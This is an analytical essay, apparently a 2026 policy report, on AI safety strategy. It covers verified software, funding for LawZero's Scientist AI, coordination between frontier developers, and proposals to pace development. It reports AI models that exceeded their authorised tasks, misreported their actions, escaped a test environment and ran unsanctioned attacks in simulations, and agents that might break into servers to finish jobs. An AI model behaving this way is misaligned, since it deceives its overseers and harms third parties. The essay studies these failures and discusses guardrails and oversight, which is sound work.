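It does need wide coverage. Consider a network with 100 entry points, where an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking through each unverified one and no chance at the others. If one success is enough to reach everything, the attacker's chance of getting in is

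1 − 0.95ᵘ,

where *u* is the number of unverified entry points. With none verified, the chance is 99.4 percent. Verifying 90 of them lowers it to 40 percent, and verifying 99 lowers it to 5 percent. The first 90 proofs together remove less than 60 percentage points, and the next nine remove another 35. Internal barriers like those in the HACMS helicopter would make partial coverage more useful, because an attacker who broke into one part would be stuck there.

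Many organisations will be slow to replace old software, and some won't know that they need to. ARIA's earlier cybersecurity call mentions "upstreaming" as one way around this, where a team contributes its verified code to a project that many products already use. If the project's maintainers accept the code, thousands of users can get it in their next update without having to know about formal verification. This is probably the best answer to the adoption problem in any of the agendas, but it works only for shared software.

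Verified systems help most against cyberattacks, though they cover only the weaknesses that the specification describes. They do little against persuasion, since a verified mail server will still deliver an AI-written lie. Digital signatures can show who sent a message, which makes impersonation harder, but they can't show that the message is true or stop a genuine account from spreading propaganda.

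Proven software could also do little to prevent attacks with biological weapons. It could stop hackers from switching off the screening in a commercial DNA synthesis machine, but it would not stop someone with their own equipment, and no software can make people immune to a virus. ARIA's thesis doesn't discuss biological weapons, but its long list of possible applications includes models of epidemics and the supply of vaccines. Better tools for these could save many lives once an outbreak had begun, but preventing one would take other measures, such as controls on materials and laboratories.

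The plan also relies on the kind of AI that it is meant to protect against. ARIA does not want anyone to trust agents blindly, and a proof checker can catch a false proof. But ARIA accepts that how much agents help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and it lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, defenders may lose their best tools just as attacks by uncontrolled AI become more likely.

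Time is also short, because the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA expects others to develop the most important applications after that. It is still working out who will maintain the tools and how verified products will reach working systems without losing the assurance that makes them valuable.

### What public money can buy

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for Scientist AI, one of these designs. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) describes the full amount as secured, but LawZero's announcement gives it as a maximum. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin, and dedicated computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

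Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero had raised US$30 million by its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by August. The new commitment is worth up to US$216 million at about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, roughly six times the August total. Nvidia, whose chips the leading developers use to build agents, also donated computing resources to LawZero (LawZero, 2026).

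It is still tiny compared with what those developers spend. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, on revenue of $10 billion. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, or $227 million a day, excluding whatever the adjustment leaves out. The entire Canadian and German commitment would cover about 23 hours of those costs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LawZero. OpenAI spends a lot of money serving customers, an expense LawZero does not yet have. LawZero can also run experiments on models that other developers have already paid to train. C$300 million may well be enough to find out whether the design works and to build a useful guardrail for particular jobs. It is unlikely to pay for a Scientist AI that keeps up with the largest agents year after year, which may be necessary if a guardrail has to understand plans made by the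 strongest models.

Public funding also leaves developers able to earn as much from agents as they did before. The two governments have aims besides safety. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) mentions their investment in LawZero together with their support for Cohere, a Canadian developer of conventional AI models, after its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has presented Scientist AI as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A government that wants its own AI industry to grow may hesitate to impose costs on it.

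Riehl notes that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Two governments are now major funders, which makes independence from governments harder to keep. Their funding also gives LawZero time to work on a product that investors might not wait for.

The money could make it possible to require an independent guardrail for AI agents. Until someone builds one, legislators can't sensibly require it, and a hospital can't ask for it in a tender. If LawZero's first products work, Canada and Germany could insist on them for every agent used in their own ministries, hospitals and power grids. Neither country is home to the leading developers, so they have little power to stop the race by law, but as customers they could refuse to buy an agent unless its supplier let the guardrail block it.

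## Whether mainstream alignment plans face the same problem

Canada and Germany can refuse to buy unsupervised agents, but the American companies that build most of the strongest agents have safety plans of their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on alignment, which means training an agent to do what its developers and users intend. They add testing, monitoring and security in case the training fails. If rivals can undermine Scientist AI by ignoring it, they may be able to undermine alignment in the same way. The argument that the two approaches are on a par has four steps:

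1. A failure at one developer can harm everyone.
2. Making agents safe costs a developer time or capability.
3. Rivals can decline to pay that cost.
4. Mainstream alignment plans therefore need coordination too.

In the invented example of six developers that each posed a 2 percent yearly risk, one developer's switch to a perfect Scientist AI cut the total risk from 11.4 to 9.6 percent. If that developer had instead kept its agents and aligned them perfectly, the total would have fallen by the same amount.

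### One careful company among several

A careful leader might also protect people from other companies' failures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Suppose the leader's agents found and repaired security holes quickly enough to halve the risk from each of the other five developers. The total risk would then be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, and the leader would not need its rivals' consent. A pure predictor couldn't make the repairs itself, so this objection favours aligned agents over Scientist AI.

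But a company has to build powerful AI quickly to stay in the lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the leader's speed pushed the other five companies to take less care, and each one's yearly risk rose from 2 to 3 percent, the total would be 14.1 percent even with perfectly aligned agents at the leading company, compared with the original 11.4 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that its race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that it could set a good example from second place. Nobody has measured how much a careful leader protects the world or how much it speeds up the race, so this objection to the first step remains unresolved.

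### Alignment that customers pay for

The second step would fail if alignment brought in enough revenue to cover its cost. Customers want an agent that does what they asked, and some evidence suggests that they notice when it doesn't. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely intelligent but bad at working out what the user wanted, and reports that feedback was mostly negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to use.

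Caution may also save time later. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up this view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A developer that fixes its security before training a model may avoid a break-in that would delay it by months.

Both points are good reasons to expect companies to pay for some alignment without any agreement, but they apply best to failures that the customer sees and suffers from. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains or leaves. If an agent finishes a job by breaking into a stranger's server, the customer may be happy with the result and never learn how the agent got it. An agent trained not to do this would finish fewer jobs. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prevent the first failure but may lose business by preventing the second, which matters more to everyone else.

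Liability could correct part of this, since the stranger could sue. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. Like Mowshowitz, he doubts liability would be enough by itself.

### Whether rivals follow a good example

Amodei's answer to the third step is what he calls a "Race to the Top", which doesn't require companies to sign anything. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

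This mechanism is real and could spread many useful habits. It probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy cheaply. A published risk report meets both conditions, but delaying a flagship model by a year is expensive even if many recruits admire the decision. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about.

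Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, is more sceptical. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. By Amodei's account, Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety, but that doesn't show that others will do the same.

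Governments can also make it harder for some rivals to race. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips. A developer without enough chips can't take full advantage of another's restraint. But these controls are also a form of coordination, because allied countries have to enforce them together.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

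The companies' safety policies support the third step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some precautions do society much less good unless the whole industry takes them. Its adoption of the framework's protocols might therefore depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

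Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. According to the website *What's Happening Now*, a later version commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts but constrains it much less than before.

Anthropic's reasoning works for only some dangers. If a rival's downloadable model already explains how to make a weapon, a second company prevents little harm by making its model refuse. But the risks of accidents at different companies add up. In the example of six developers, the sixth adds 1.8 percentage points to the total risk, nearly all of its own 2 percent. It would add only one point if the other five already had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A policy that relaxes safeguards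 against both kinds of danger whenever a rival is careless would let one reckless company lower the standard for everyone.

Conditional promises can still be useful. In a Stag Hunt, promising "I will be careful if you are" can bring about cooperation, provided each side can see what the other does. A company might also be unable to keep a promise to be careful whatever happened.

OpenAI's more recent documents cover precautions a company can take alone. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind aviation regulators expect, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers isolated test environments, monitoring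 of models in internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A developer could take all these precautions perfectly and still face a catastrophe caused by a competitor.

### Proposals to slow down together

By late 2026, staff at leading AI companies were making the fourth step of the argument themselves. In June, two senior Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow frontier development, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. In July, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can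 get* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134. The letter doesn't show that their employers agreed, but people who thought one company could solve the problem would have had little reason to ask for an international effort.

Amodei joined them in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In Part 2, published on 30 November, he still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

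*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the five elements of the law he wants, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to help build the next one. They also could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

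Anthropic has started to follow some of these rules voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff from capability work to safety, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Parekh notes that Anthropic calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

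Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days in law, so Anthropic is bearing less than a quarter of it alone. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *W* days, the company keeps using the old model and does work that the new one would have done in *W* / *r* days, so it loses

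*W* × (1 − 1 / *r*) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A developer therefore gives up little by waiting voluntarily while each model is only slightly better than the last at AI research, but much more when models improve that research dramatically. Anthropic or a rival would then be most tempted to shorten the wait, even though the danger of runaway self-improvement would also be greatest.

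Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They ask developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, solving alignment would not remove the need for an agreement.

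Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggest perplexity as the measure, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average loss, where the loss on each word is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next word. A model that always gave the correct word a 25 percent chance would have a perplexity of 4.

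Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that developers could game a limit on loss and that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore spend more on reinforcement learning without changing its loss.

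A limit on loss would be perverse for Scientist AI. It would hold back a system whose main purpose is to predict, and it would push developers towards the training on results that Bengio's group wants to avoid.

Other measures have problems too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is automated, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

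Competition also makes checking harder. Anthropic gave the testing nonprofit METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions on risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable precaution in a race, but it means rivals have to trust METR's judgement when they decide whether to slow down.

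METR also can't punish anyone. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. Bills that would create such penalties are still pending in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which could help, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coldly.

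### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

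*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful but also more likely to work around a restriction. The case therefore supports the second step of the parity argument better than a simple software fault would.

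OpenAI accepted this safety tax without any promise from its competitors. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event. Anthropic could take advantage of the delay, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong incentives to release their latest models regardless. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had already paused some frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Altman and Brockman say that another pause, in September, came "at a real competitive cost".

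So a leading company will sometimes give up an advantage for safety when no law or treaty requires it, and any account of the race in which every developer always chooses speed is wrong. But OpenAI gave up little, because it kept the base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A delay of a month or two is weak evidence of whether a company would give up a year, or stop using agents altogether.

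It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI sacrificed by cancelling the release, since a deceptive agent that ignores its instructions might have sold badly or exposed the company to lawsuits. The cancellation did not leave the market safe, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Mowshowitz thought the replacement still seemed "pretty misaligned".

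No outside body made the decision to shelve the model or checked what OpenAI did with it internally. Jackson credits OpenAI for the choice but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Two months later, Anthropic announced its own six-week delay. The two companies may be starting to match each other's pace informally, or each may have had its own reasons. There is no way to know yet, because neither made its delay conditional on the other's.

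### What each plan asks of everyone else

The parity argument shows that mainstream developers need coordination, but not that they need as much of it as the alternative designs do. The plans differ in who has to comply, for how long, what those parties give up, and how anyone would check.

| Plan | Who must comply | For how long | What they give up | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned agents with a legal speed limit (Amodei) | Companies at or near the frontier, and eventually China | While AI outpaces safety work | Weeks or months per model | Tests and evaluators inside companies |
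| Limits on superintelligence (OpenAI) | Every frontier developer | Until safeguards justify each step, perhaps indefinitely | Any capability above the limit | Perplexity and other measures; no inspector named |
| A guardrail on every dangerous agent | Everyone who builds or runs one | As long as such agents exist | Some delay, computing and wrongly blocked actions | Confirm that the guardrail is on, including in private use |
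| Superhuman AI only with safety guarantees (Dalrymple, 2024) | Every serious competitor | About 10 to 15 years | Most of AI's value in the meantime | Certificates, plus a search for uncertified systems |
| Non-agentic AI only | Everyone able to run a capable agent | Permanently, unless society can withstand agents | Work that requires unattended action | Training records, and permissions wherever AI runs |

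On these terms, non-agentic and provably safe AI need broader and longer restraint than mainstream alignment plans. A regulator could put evaluators inside five companies for two years, but not beside everyone who might run a predictor in a loop. Scientist AI used as a guardrail is the exception, because it leaves agents in use and can reduce risk even if only some developers adopt it.

But the mainstream plans look narrower partly because they leave out what happens later. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each new model doubled the speed of research, and a US law imposed a 90-day wait each time, American developers would lose 45 days per model. Four such waits would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down. Makers of downloadable models would also eventually reach the same capabilities, and the leading companies'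 alignment work would not make those makers careful.

Amodei's limited restraint is therefore enough only if aligned agents can protect the world from later unaligned ones. If they can't, mainstream developers will eventually need rules as broad as those for a non-agentic world. The Council on Foreign Relations thought even Anthropic's June warning understated the barriers to controlling the technology (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

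Bengio answers the charge that his approach demands too much with a hope he expressed in 2025, that the benefits of safe AI would make agreement easier. Those benefits make restraint more attractive, but they don't reduce the number of parties that have to comply. Suppose an agreement needs five companies, each 95 percent likely to keep it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If the benefits raised each party's likelihood to 99 percent but the agreement had to cover 50 parties, the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. The benefits would have to make cheating very unattractive to offset the larger number of parties, and they do least for armed forces, which want agents for the actions they can take.

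By October 2026, Bengio no longer thought sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time, even though frontier AI companies were asking for it (Bengio 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He rejected the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use such AI responsibly. He thought no country or company was ready to build it safely. He asked employees who put safety first to leave, and said that LawZero and similar groups were short of time and people. He also said that LawZero had a plan to raise billions more.

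Bengio's appeal relies on the same competition for talent as Amodei's Race to the Top, but uses it to draw people away from frontier companies. He argues that safety work inside those companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a safety researcher does more good at LawZero. The shelved Astra model is evidence against this, since OpenAI's own evaluations caught the model's deception and the company's safety staff helped keep it off the market. If OpenAI had lost those people, it might have released the model.

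The call also has a coordination problem. If one researcher resigns, the company can hire a replacement, perhaps someone less cautious, and keep its schedule. It would struggle if most of the people who signed the July letter left together, but each of them has to decide without knowing what the others will do.
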